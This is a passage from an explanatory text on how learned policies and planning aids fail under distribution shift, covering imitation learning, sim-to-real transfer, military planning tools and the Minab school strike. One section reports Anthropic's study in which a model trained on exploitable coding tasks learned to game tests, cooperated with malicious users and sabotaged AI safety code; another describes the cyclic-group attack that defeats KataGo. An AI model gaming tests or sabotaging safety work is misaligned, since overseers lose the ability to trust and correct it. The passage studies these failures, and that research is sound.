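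T appears twice because there are T chances to make an error and each error can spoil up to T steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. If the policy errs with probability ε at every step, the chance that its first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it fails on all T − t + 1 remaining steps. Multiplying these two quantities and summing over t gives an expected 4.9 or so failed steps for the figures above. The expected number can reach 10 if the errors come early. For example, a policy that errs 10% of the time at the first step and never afterwards also has an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, but it loses the whole flight one time in ten.

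This is a worst case, and a drone that drifts but soon finds the road again loses very little. An ordinary held-out test can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only images from the pilot's own flights. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore recommends running a policy through whole tasks as well as measuring how well it predicts the expert.

### Collecting labels where the policy goes

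Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Developers first train a policy on the expert's recordings, as before. They then let the policy act, record the states it reaches and ask the expert what to do in each one. They add these states and answers to the training set, train a new policy on all the data so far, and repeat. If the first policy lets the drone drift left, the next one learns from pictures with the road at the right-hand edge, labelled with the pilot's answer, "steer right".

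This can remove one factor of T. The extra cost is now at most about uTε, because each of the T steps adds at most u times the chance of an error at that step. Here ε is the policy's error rate in the states it visits itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the pilot can always recover at a cost of three steps, the limit for the example is 0.3 instead of 10. But if a single error can send the drone into a hillside, u can be as large as T and the limit is quadratic again. The guarantee holds only after enough rounds of training, and ε will be small only if some policy of the chosen type does well on all the collected states.

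Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen. In a *Super Mario Bros.* simulator, plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert had always jumped well before reaching one. The iterative methods got him unstuck after collecting examples of that situation.

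Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, used one such round to train policies for simulated air hockey. Their expert was another network, so it could label 20,000 episodes for each type of policy they compared. DAgger is harder to use on a real drone, because a human pilot would have to label the frames and someone would have to let an unfinished policy fly it.

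### When plain imitation works, and when it is worse

Later theory is more favourable to plain imitation in some settings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trained policies with the logarithmic loss commonly used for classifiers, treating the expert's action as the correct answer. Summed over an episode, this loss measures the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's whole sequence of actions, so a low loss limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert at any point.

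Let n be the number of recorded episodes and C the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. Ignoring constant factors, the older analysis bounds the extra loss by T² × C/n, while Foster and colleagues bound it by T × C/n. If C/n is 0.001 and T is 100, the bound falls from 10 to 0.1, with no further help from the expert.

This result requires that one of the candidate policies match the expert, that the same network choose the actions at every step, and that the expert always take the same action in the same state. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert's actions vary. The drone might fail the first condition, because a pilot may remember a junction from a minute ago and a network that receives only the current picture can't. Where all three conditions hold, Foster and colleagues prove that DAgger-style methods can't improve on the guarantee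 without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not widen the gap between policy and expert.

A policy that sets a steering angle will nearly always be off by some fraction of a degree, whereas one that chooses between four buttons can press exactly the right one. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the expert being imitated steers smoothly and the vehicle naturally settles after a disturbance. For example, a one-millimetre error that grew by 10% per step would be about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and 14 metres after 100.

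The proof uses two hypothetical vehicles that respond differently to steering. The recordings aren't enough to determine which one the policy is controlling, and imitating the expert closely enough on one would make the other unstable. Leaving the controls alone would keep both stable but would not imitate the expert.

The theorem covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone, with at most a fixed amount of randomness. Exponential growth is not inevitable, because the theorem describes the worst case and the walking robot in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain imitation can succeed if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's path. If the vehicle may be unstable and the recordings lack that spread, no method that learns from them alone can rule out exponential growth.

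Two common robotics practices can help limit these errors. Action chunking has the policy plan several actions and carry them out before taking a new observation. Noise injection disturbs the expert's actions during recording, which pushes the drone off the road so that the data show how the pilot brings it back. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially in systems that are stable without feedback. Noise injection works for some systems that aren't stable without feedback, as long as the expert's own control keeps them stable.

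Researchers disagree about how much compounding errors matter in practice. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that chunking helps mostly because human experts use their memory, while most robot policies see only the last frame or two. In four simulated tasks, they replaced demonstrations that depended on memory with ones that depended only on the current state, and the policies then did best with little or no chunking. On a furniture-assembly task, measures against compounding errors had a much smaller effect on the best chunk length. Their policies learned from at least 200 demonstrations, and they suggest that compounding may matter more when data are scarce.

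### The gap between simulator and reality

A policy can learn by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, instead of copying an expert. It can then practise recovering from its own mistakes, which removes much of the problem that DAgger addresses. But it learns how the simulated drone behaves, and a real drone may behave differently because the simulator may leave out wind near the ground, motor delays or camera noise. This difference is called the simulator-to-reality gap.

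Small errors in simulated dynamics can add up in much the same way as imitation errors. Kearns and Singh proved an early version of this result, known as the simulation lemma, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the simulator has the right rewards and starting states. For every state and action, let δ be the largest possible difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any set of next states. Then for any fixed policy over T steps:

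difference between simulated and real total reward ≤ δ × T(T − 1)/2

At each step, the simulated and real flights have at most a δ chance of diverging, and after that every remaining reward may differ. With δ = 0.001, the difference in total reward is at most about 5 points out of 100 for a flight of 100 steps. For a flight of 1,000 steps, which takes only 20 seconds at 50 commands a second, the limit is about 500 points out of 1,000, which gives almost no assurance.

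Simulator errors multiply along a path, according to a formula that Wibowo and colleagues take from earlier work. For the same policy and starting state, the probability of a path in the simulator divided by its probability in reality equals the product of the corresponding ratios at each step. If every step of a successful 100-step flight is 2% more likely in the simulator than in reality, the whole flight is about seven times as likely in the simulator.

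Training makes this worse because it searches for policies with high simulated reward. A policy can earn a high reward by flying well or by reaching states where the simulator overestimates reward. Suppose 1,000 policies would each score 50 points in reality, but their simulated scores are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5. The highest simulated score would be about 66, but that policy would still score 50 on the real drone. Once a policy exploits a simulator error, reinforcement learning can also keep adjusting the policy to exploit it more.

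*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case from the 1990s. Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a system that would stop aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier. Some of the algorithm's solutions applied so much force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. These solutions got perfect scores but would have destroyed a real aircraft.

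### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation is a common response to the gap between simulator and reality. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for properties such as mass, sensor noise, lighting and texture. The policy has to do well on average across all of them, so it can't rely on one setting. It also benefits less from exploiting an error that exists in only a few versions of the simulator.

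The method can make a policy more cautious than necessary. Suppose the real drone weighs 2 kg, but developers randomise its mass between 2 and 3 kg in simulation and the policy can't detect the actual mass. With the same braking force, a 3 kg drone slows down only two-thirds as fast, so it must fly about 18% slower to stop within the same distance. A policy that is safe for every mass will therefore fly the 2 kg drone more slowly than it needs to. A policy with memory could avoid some of this slowdown by estimating the mass from how the drone responds. Covering more conditions also takes more simulated experience.

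Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) state in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* that the policy should work in reality if the real properties lie inside the randomised range. In the example, a 4 kg drone lies outside that range, and so does a 2.5 kg drone in gusty wind if the training did not randomise wind. The second failure is harder to foresee, and widening the mass range would not prevent it.

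Danesh and colleagues note that developers have no clear guidance on what to randomise, and usually find out whether they chose well by trying the policy on the real machine. Their method widens the range of randomisation in stages until several estimates of the policy's value agree on a small sample of recorded data from the target setting. Other options include detectors that monitor an episode and methods that adapt the policy after an alarm. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies policies that may abstain when the dynamics have changed arbitrarily.

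### Robot policies in LIBERO-Pro2.0

Modern robot policies learn from large collections of demonstrations, and many combine camera images with written instructions. They do very well on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated table-top tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 of these policies on eight tasks under changed conditions. It made 22 kinds of change before an episode began and 20 kinds while the robot was already moving. The table gives success rates for six of the policies:

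| Policy | Original conditions | Changed before the episode | Changed during the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |

Across all 17 policies, the success rate fell by an average of about 32 percentage points when conditions changed before the episode and 26.5 points when they changed during it. A policy's original score was a poor predictor of how much its success rate would fall. FastWAM beat π0.5 by 4.5 points under the original conditions but did worse under both kinds of change.

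Some policies behaved as if they were replaying a familiar movement. When the researchers removed the target object, a policy still made the grasping motion. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless text, it moved in nearly the same way as before. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not claim that this proves memorisation, but the behaviour fits shortcut learning, since in the training data an object's usual location predicts where to reach.

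The averages also hide very large differences between results. After one change to how the robot executed its commands, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded 5% of the time or less, while the other two succeeded 72% and 87% of the time. The timing of a change mattered as well. LingBot-VA succeeded 6.3% of the time when the researchers changed the camera before the episode, but 60.8% of the time when they made a related change during it. When they changed where the object had to go, LingBot-VA did better if the change came before the episode (56.7%) than during it (29.2%).

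Observing the scene more often did not reliably help. In tests of five policies on five changes during the episode, success averaged 21.6% when each policy carried out its whole planned chunk of actions, 24.1% when it took a new observation halfway through, and 19.2% when it took one after an eighth of the chunk. Robots that replayed actions from an undisturbed run did worse than ones that carried on, with average falls of 17 to 41 points, because the replayed actions suited the scene as it was before the change.

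Success rates fell most when changes were combined. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time under one change and 92.5% under another. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 65% of the time under both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. This result needs a larger test, because most of the successes might have come from a single task that remained easy. There were only eight tasks, and all five policies tested on this combination scored between 9% and 13%, close to the 12.5% that success on one task in eight would produce.

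Extra training helped with some changes. The researchers trained π0.5 on eight other tasks, with ten demonstrations each, and tested it on the original eight under five kinds of change that the extra training had included. Its average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two-thirds of that gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a moved camera, success reached only 20.8%. Since LIBERO is a simulator, all these figures measure how policies cope with changes between simulated settings, not the loss when a policy moves to a real robot.

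### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has taken learned policies from simulated air combat to a full-size fighter aircraft. In its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, a policy from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The policies received perfect information about the opponent's position, which real sensors can't supply. Heron's policy also made many head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules prohibit because of the risk of collision. Training a policy only to win does less to discourage such attacks in a simulator, where a collision kills nobody.

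In December 2022, developers loaded air-combat software into the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test new control systems. Safety pilots stayed on board. DARPA reported in *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the first flights had no major problems but some results differed from the simulations. By September 2023, the X-62A was flying practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

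According to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The flights show that a team can get a simulator-trained policy flying a fighter within a year if it can keep changing the software between flights, but not that the policy can fly one without further work.

The number of lines of code changed is a poor measure of the simulator-to-reality gap. Some changes may have corrected differences between the simulated and real aircraft, while others may have added manoeuvres or enforced safety rules. The count may also leave out retraining, which changes a network's parameters rather than its code. DARPA did not disclose who won the dogfights, and without comparable results from the simulator and the aircraft, nobody outside the programme can work out how much performance the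 policies lost.

Engineers later used the same aircraft to test a safeguard called Guardrails, which can alter commands to keep an aircraft within set limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that Guardrails completed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Because a human was flying, the tests are evidence about the safeguard, not about how well air-combat policies transfer from simulator to reality.

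### Skills that transfer with the wrong aim

The policies described so far failed because they lost their skill. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy keeps its skill in new conditions but uses it to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles and enemies but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

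The agent earned its reward only for getting the coin, so the reward was correct throughout. But "get the coin" and "go to the far right" led to the same behaviour in every training level, so an agent following either goal earned the same reward. This is another case of underspecification, like the vehicle shapes and the tyre marks. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in a larger share of the training levels, agents missed it less often on their way to the end.

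"Aim" here is shorthand for what the agent's behaviour achieves across different levels, and needn't imply that the agent wanted anything. Distinguishing the two kinds of failure matters because they look different to an observer. If a search drone can't handle the wind, it wobbles or crashes. A drone that has learned to follow roads, because simulated vehicles were always on roads, may fly perfectly over an empty road while the vehicles cross open ground. An operator who judges the drone by how well it flies won't notice this failure.

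Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a related problem in a language model. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, much like exploiting an error in a simulator. For example, a program can exit early with a signal that makes the testing software record a pass, even though the tests never ran.

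The researchers started with a pretrained model and gave it information about such tricks, either in extra training documents or in its prompts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks, for instance by cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

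The researchers also tried standard safety training, in which the model learns from human preferences about its answers, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests, but some of the bad behaviour remained in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes a series of actions. A developer who tested it only with chat questions would have concluded that the training had worked.

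These figures don't estimate how often ordinary models behave this way, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks that allowed them. The study does show that the effect of safety training, like that of other training, may not extend to situations its examples leave out. More varied safety training reduced the problem, much as DAgger improves a policy by adding examples from the states the policy reaches. Preventing the cheating also worked. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other tasks, although the model still learned to cheat.

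## Tactical recommendations outside the conditions they were built for

Unlike a policy that flies a drone, planning software leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces are starting to use such software to propose courses of action, which are plans that assign forces or resources to tasks. A commander can accept, change or reject a plan, but has to know which conditions the software accounted for in order to stop one that doesn't suit the actual conditions.

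### How a planning aid produces a course of action

Suppose the army's search drone finds an enemy missile launcher and a planning aid has to propose a way to destroy it. The aid starts with a list of friendly forces, including their positions, fuel and weapons, and a list of targets in order of priority. It also needs a map, a weather report and rules, such as a ban on striking certain places.

The aid then generates options, but it usually can't try every possible plan. If ten aircraft can each go to any of eight targets, there are 8¹⁰ combinations, or more than a billion, even ignoring routes and timing. Classical optimisation software uses mathematical rules to discard most of these without examining each one. A policy trained by reinforcement learning builds a plan one assignment at a time, and a language model reads a briefing and writes the plan as text.

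Finally, the aid scores the options and ranks them. A simple one might compute:

score = 100p − 50q − t

Here p is the chance of destroying the target, q is the chance of losing an aircraft and t is the time in minutes. With invented figures for the launcher, the ranking looks like this:

| Option | p | q | t | Score in clear sky | Score under low cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with laser-guided missile | 90% | 5% | 10 | 77.5 | 17.5 |
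| Jet with satellite-guided bomb | 80% | 5% | 15 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Rocket artillery | 60% | 0% | 5 | 55 | 55 |

The drone's estimated 90% chance of success comes from trials in clear desert weather. Low cloud blocks the laser and cuts that chance to 30%, which makes the jet the best choice. But if the developers did not build the aid to account for cloud, it will recommend the drone in any weather, with a score of 77.5. The drone is available, has enough fuel and breaks no rule, so an officer who checks those things will find nothing wrong. The drone remains the best choice as long as its real chance of success is above 75%, so a smaller error would do no harm.

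Assumptions can also enter through the scoring formula, or reward. A penalty of fifty points for each lost aircraft may suit a force with plenty of spares but be far too low for one that is running out. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a RAND study of AI-assisted mission planning, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) warn that the choice of reward can drastically change an AI planner's behaviour, often in unexpected ways. They also note that developers have to trade a simulator's speed against its accuracy. A policy trained in a fast simulator that leaves out cloud has never had to allow for it.

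Real systems compare options in a similar way. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the Pentagon's main targeting platform. In public demonstrations, a user picks a target detected by computer vision and compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. A recommendation algorithm can also propose and rank the weapons.

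### Fixed problems and changing ones

In the mission-planning volume of RAND's series on AI for warfighters, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) compared reinforcement learning with classical optimisation on a simulated task, finding a route for a group of aircraft through enemy air defences. Reinforcement learning typically did worse, which did not surprise them because classical methods exist to solve well-defined problems. If planners know where every radar is and how far it reaches, an optimiser can search directly for the route with the least risk.

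Scholl and colleagues also concluded that a learned policy can respond better when the situation changes. If a new missile battery appears during the flight, the optimiser's route doesn't account for it, and someone has to run the calculation again. A policy takes the new situation as input and gives the next move almost at once. They therefore recommend reinforcement learning as a fast-reacting aid, for use on board a drone or at a headquarters that needs a new flight plan in seconds. Even if the quick plan is second-rate, it gives the operators time to make a better one by their usual methods.

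This advantage doesn't mean that the policy can cope with distribution shift. If it trained on thousands of flights with surprise batteries, another surprise battery is still in-distribution. But if every battery in training had a range of 40 km and the enemy brings one with a range of 80 km, the policy may respond just as fast and send the aircraft straight into the new battery's range. An optimiser would make the same mistake if its data still gave the old range, but an engineer could correct that number and rerun the optimiser without retraining.

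Wider command tasks are harder still. Another RAND study, *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), examined extending reinforcement learning from strategy games to decisions about whole operations. The data requirements grow with the size of the task and may exceed what the Pentagon can supply. People are also unlikely to trust plans for a process too large for them to evaluate. Bunch and colleagues found solutions to individual problems in the literature, but none that solves all the problems a broad application would probably have. They advise starting with narrow uses.

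### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-known tests of planning aids against military staff are the US Air Force's 2025 DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. The Air Force claimed that in DASH-1, held that summer, AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

In DASH-2, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that choose the best available weapon for a given target. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said the tools generated ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. The tools therefore produced plans about 400 times as fast. But Claude said the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right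 kind of sensor in particular weather.

The official account is more favourable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, a release from the wing that helped run the experiment, Henley writes that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts could be true if staff also made many mistakes, but neither gives the staff's score.

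According to Henley, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of those 300 would be wrong, and if 90% were valid, 30 would be. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to check those for a single problem. In practice the officer would look only at the few that the software ranked highest, so the share of valid solutions among those matters more than the overall share, but neither account reports it.

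DASH-3, in the autumn, used harder problems. Teams from the US, Canada and the UK had to plan airstrikes and move aircraft from a damaged base, but also investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled Navy ship that was drifting. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the results in the words of Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project. The main figures from both experiments are:

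| | AI tools | Human staff | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, speed | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | Claude, quoted by Breaking Defense |
| DASH-2, quality | "On par" with humans | No figure | Henley |
| DASH-3, speed | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes | Ohlund and Henley |
| DASH-3, quality | 97% valid (best tool) | 48% valid | Ohlund and Henley |

The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, and Henley does not give the others' scores or the number of plans the Air Force judged. The winner's score is partly luck, as it is with policies chosen for their simulated scores. If seven tools each produced valid plans 90% of the time and the judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would be about 97% on average. But luck of that size can't explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%.

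The 48% also doesn't measure how well staff do their normal work. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund explains that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar work. Most of them had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked under heavy time pressure, with unclassified substitutes for their usual data.

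The scenario was new to the tools as well. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which covered the commander's intent and the chance that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. Unlike the best tools, people forgot parts of it. This is evidence that planning software can use unfamiliar information if someone supplies it. But the company behind the 97% had prepared the briefing for its tool by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written parts. The result therefore applies to the tool together with its developers, who may not be present when a staff uses it in a war.

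None of these accounts describes a test outside the scenarios the teams had prepared their tools for. Such a test would freeze the software and change one condition at a time, for instance by adding a weapon that is missing from the spreadsheets. Weather would be a good condition to start with, given the DASH-2 error, but the simulation couldn't fully represent it, so in DASH-3 people announced effects such as a closed airfield. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

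### A superhuman Go program that loses

The board game Go allows a more controlled test because the rules never change, nobody disputes who won, and researchers can play thousands of games against the same program. KataGo, a freely available program, plays Go better than any human. Like a planning aid, it recommends a move and estimates the chance of success.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo superhuman. Human amateurs can beat the program, so it didn't win by playing Go well.

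In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo surround one of its small groups with a ring of stones, known as a cyclic group, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo recommends moves elsewhere and keeps rating its position as won until it can no longer save the ring. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and such rings are rare in ordinary games, so its training did little to correct this error.

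KataGo also looks ahead before it moves, and each position it examines is called a visit. The attack can beat KataGo even at ten million visits per move. Looking further ahead doesn't reliably help because the same neural network evaluates the positions the search reaches. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

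KataGo's developers then added cyclic positions to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, which mostly won with new versions of the cyclic attack.

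The weakness barely matters against an opponent who isn't looking for it. Suppose a dangerous ring forms in one ordinary game in 10,000. A developer who played 1,000 test games would have a 90% chance of never seeing one, and the rings would hardly lower KataGo's average results. But an opponent who knows how to make the ring can produce it in nearly every game. Expected loss over the deployment distribution is a sensible measure of risk when conditions change by chance, but when an opponent can choose the conditions, developers need to know the worst the opponent can cause.

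The same applies to the planning aid that ignores cloud. If the weather is usually clear, the aid may do little damage over a year, but an enemy who learns of the fault can move its launchers on cloudy days. The enemy would normally find it harder to practise against the aid than Wang and colleagues found it to practise against KataGo, which anyone can download. But secrecy isn't a complete defence, because the attack on KataGo also worked on other strong Go programs that it hadn't trained against. An enemy might likewise learn enough from a similar product to exploit the aid.

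### Target recognition in Project Maven

A planning aid often gets its list of targets from another model, so it can make a sensible plan for a target that isn't there. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, includes computer-vision models that label objects in drone and satellite images. The Maven Smart System combines those labels with other intelligence.

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, repeats accuracy figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%.

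The detector's 60% overall accuracy depends on how often the conditions were bad. If they were bad for a quarter of the images and accuracy on those was 30%, accuracy on the rest must have been 70%. In a winter when three-quarters of the images are taken in bad conditions, the detector would be right only 40% of the time, but a commander who knew only the overall figure would expect 60%.

Distribution shift may explain only part of the fall below 30%. Fog and darkness also remove information from the images, which makes the task harder for anyone. To separate the two causes, researchers would need human analysts' scores on the same images. If the analysts also fell to 30%, the missing information would explain most of the drop. If they stayed near 84%, better training data should help a good deal.

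These figures are also old. CSIS writes that by all accounts the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives no newer accuracy figure. That assessment measured productivity and found that about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This doesn't show how often the system's labels were right, and CSIS notes that human analysts still have to validate them.

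Camouflage is a further problem because the enemy controls it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

### The school in Minab

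Software can also recommend the wrong action because a record is out of date. This may have contributed to the attack on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, US air strikes on the school killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, though other counts are higher.

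The site had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that dates the wall between the school and the compound to between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible by 2017.

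US intelligence databases still listed the site of the Minab school as a military facility. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that an analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder relays a similar account from the Los Angeles Times, in which investigators found a missed note and systems that did not exchange data.

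US forces were using the Maven Smart System in the campaign. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on it to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. That does not establish what it did in this case, and sources disagree about how far AI was to blame:

- Former military officials told Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people were at fault. Reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images.
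- Bloomberg, as The Straits Times reports, found that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds from the same reporting that some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.
- Palantir, the company that builds the platform, told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

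The Pentagon had still not released its report by mid-October 2026, so the claim of over-reliance rests on officials who described the findings to journalists. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. As Hindustan Times describes it, that finding concerns how the attack was carried out and does not settle what the software did.

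If the reports about the database are right, the failure resembles concept shift, because the same coordinates once marked a military building and later marked a school. But the outdated entry was in a database, not in a model, so retraining a model would not have corrected it. Even a faultless planner could have chosen a suitable missile for the wrong building. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of this campaign. If 99% of the entries in a target list of that size were up to date, about ten would still be out of date.

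A model may fail to detect such a mistake even with current pictures. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) describes a test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Vals gave several models satellite photographs of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025, in which the wall is visible, and asked them to mark military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model. The test was simplified, and the models were asked to mark targets, not to check whether an existing record was still correct. The results do not show that any model contributed to the real attack, but they suggest that staff need to test whether a general-purpose model can identify a school before relying on it to do so. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said that current frontier systems are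 not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

### Why language-model planners have no clear limits

Developers can state the limits of a narrow tool fairly precisely. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) mentions software that works out which areas an observer, such as a sniper, can see from a given point. Engineers can list the kinds of terrain they tested it on and compare its results with what a person sees on the ground.

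Users can type any request into a language model. In some early demonstrations, a single assistant identified enemy units, looked up facts about countries, analysed intelligence, generated courses of action and sent commands to a drone or other vehicle. Probasco and colleagues worry that operators will use such a system for untested tasks, especially because a conversational interface encourages them to treat it like a human companion. They therefore suggest that commanders ask how well the system's proper and improper uses have been defined.

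A short test can't supply that definition. If a planner produces a valid plan for all 20 problems in an exercise like DASH-2, its failure rate on further problems of the same kind could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If the next operation involves different terrain, weapons and enemy tactics, the 14% limit no longer applies. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental language-model planner. COA-GPT's early tests used a militarised version of the video game *StarCraft II*, which covers a small part of what a real staff might ask of the planner.

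Probasco and colleagues also ask whether the training data support the system's conclusions. The data can support some parts of a plan better than others. Engineers understand how missiles and aircraft move and can check a simulation of them against trials, but they have no comparable way to check a simulation of how a population will react to an attack. Data on the enemy are often scarce because the enemy hides its most valuable equipment, and for rare events such as uprisings there may be a few hundred past cases at most. A plan may therefore present sound fuel calculations and a poorly supported guess about the enemy's response with equal confidence.

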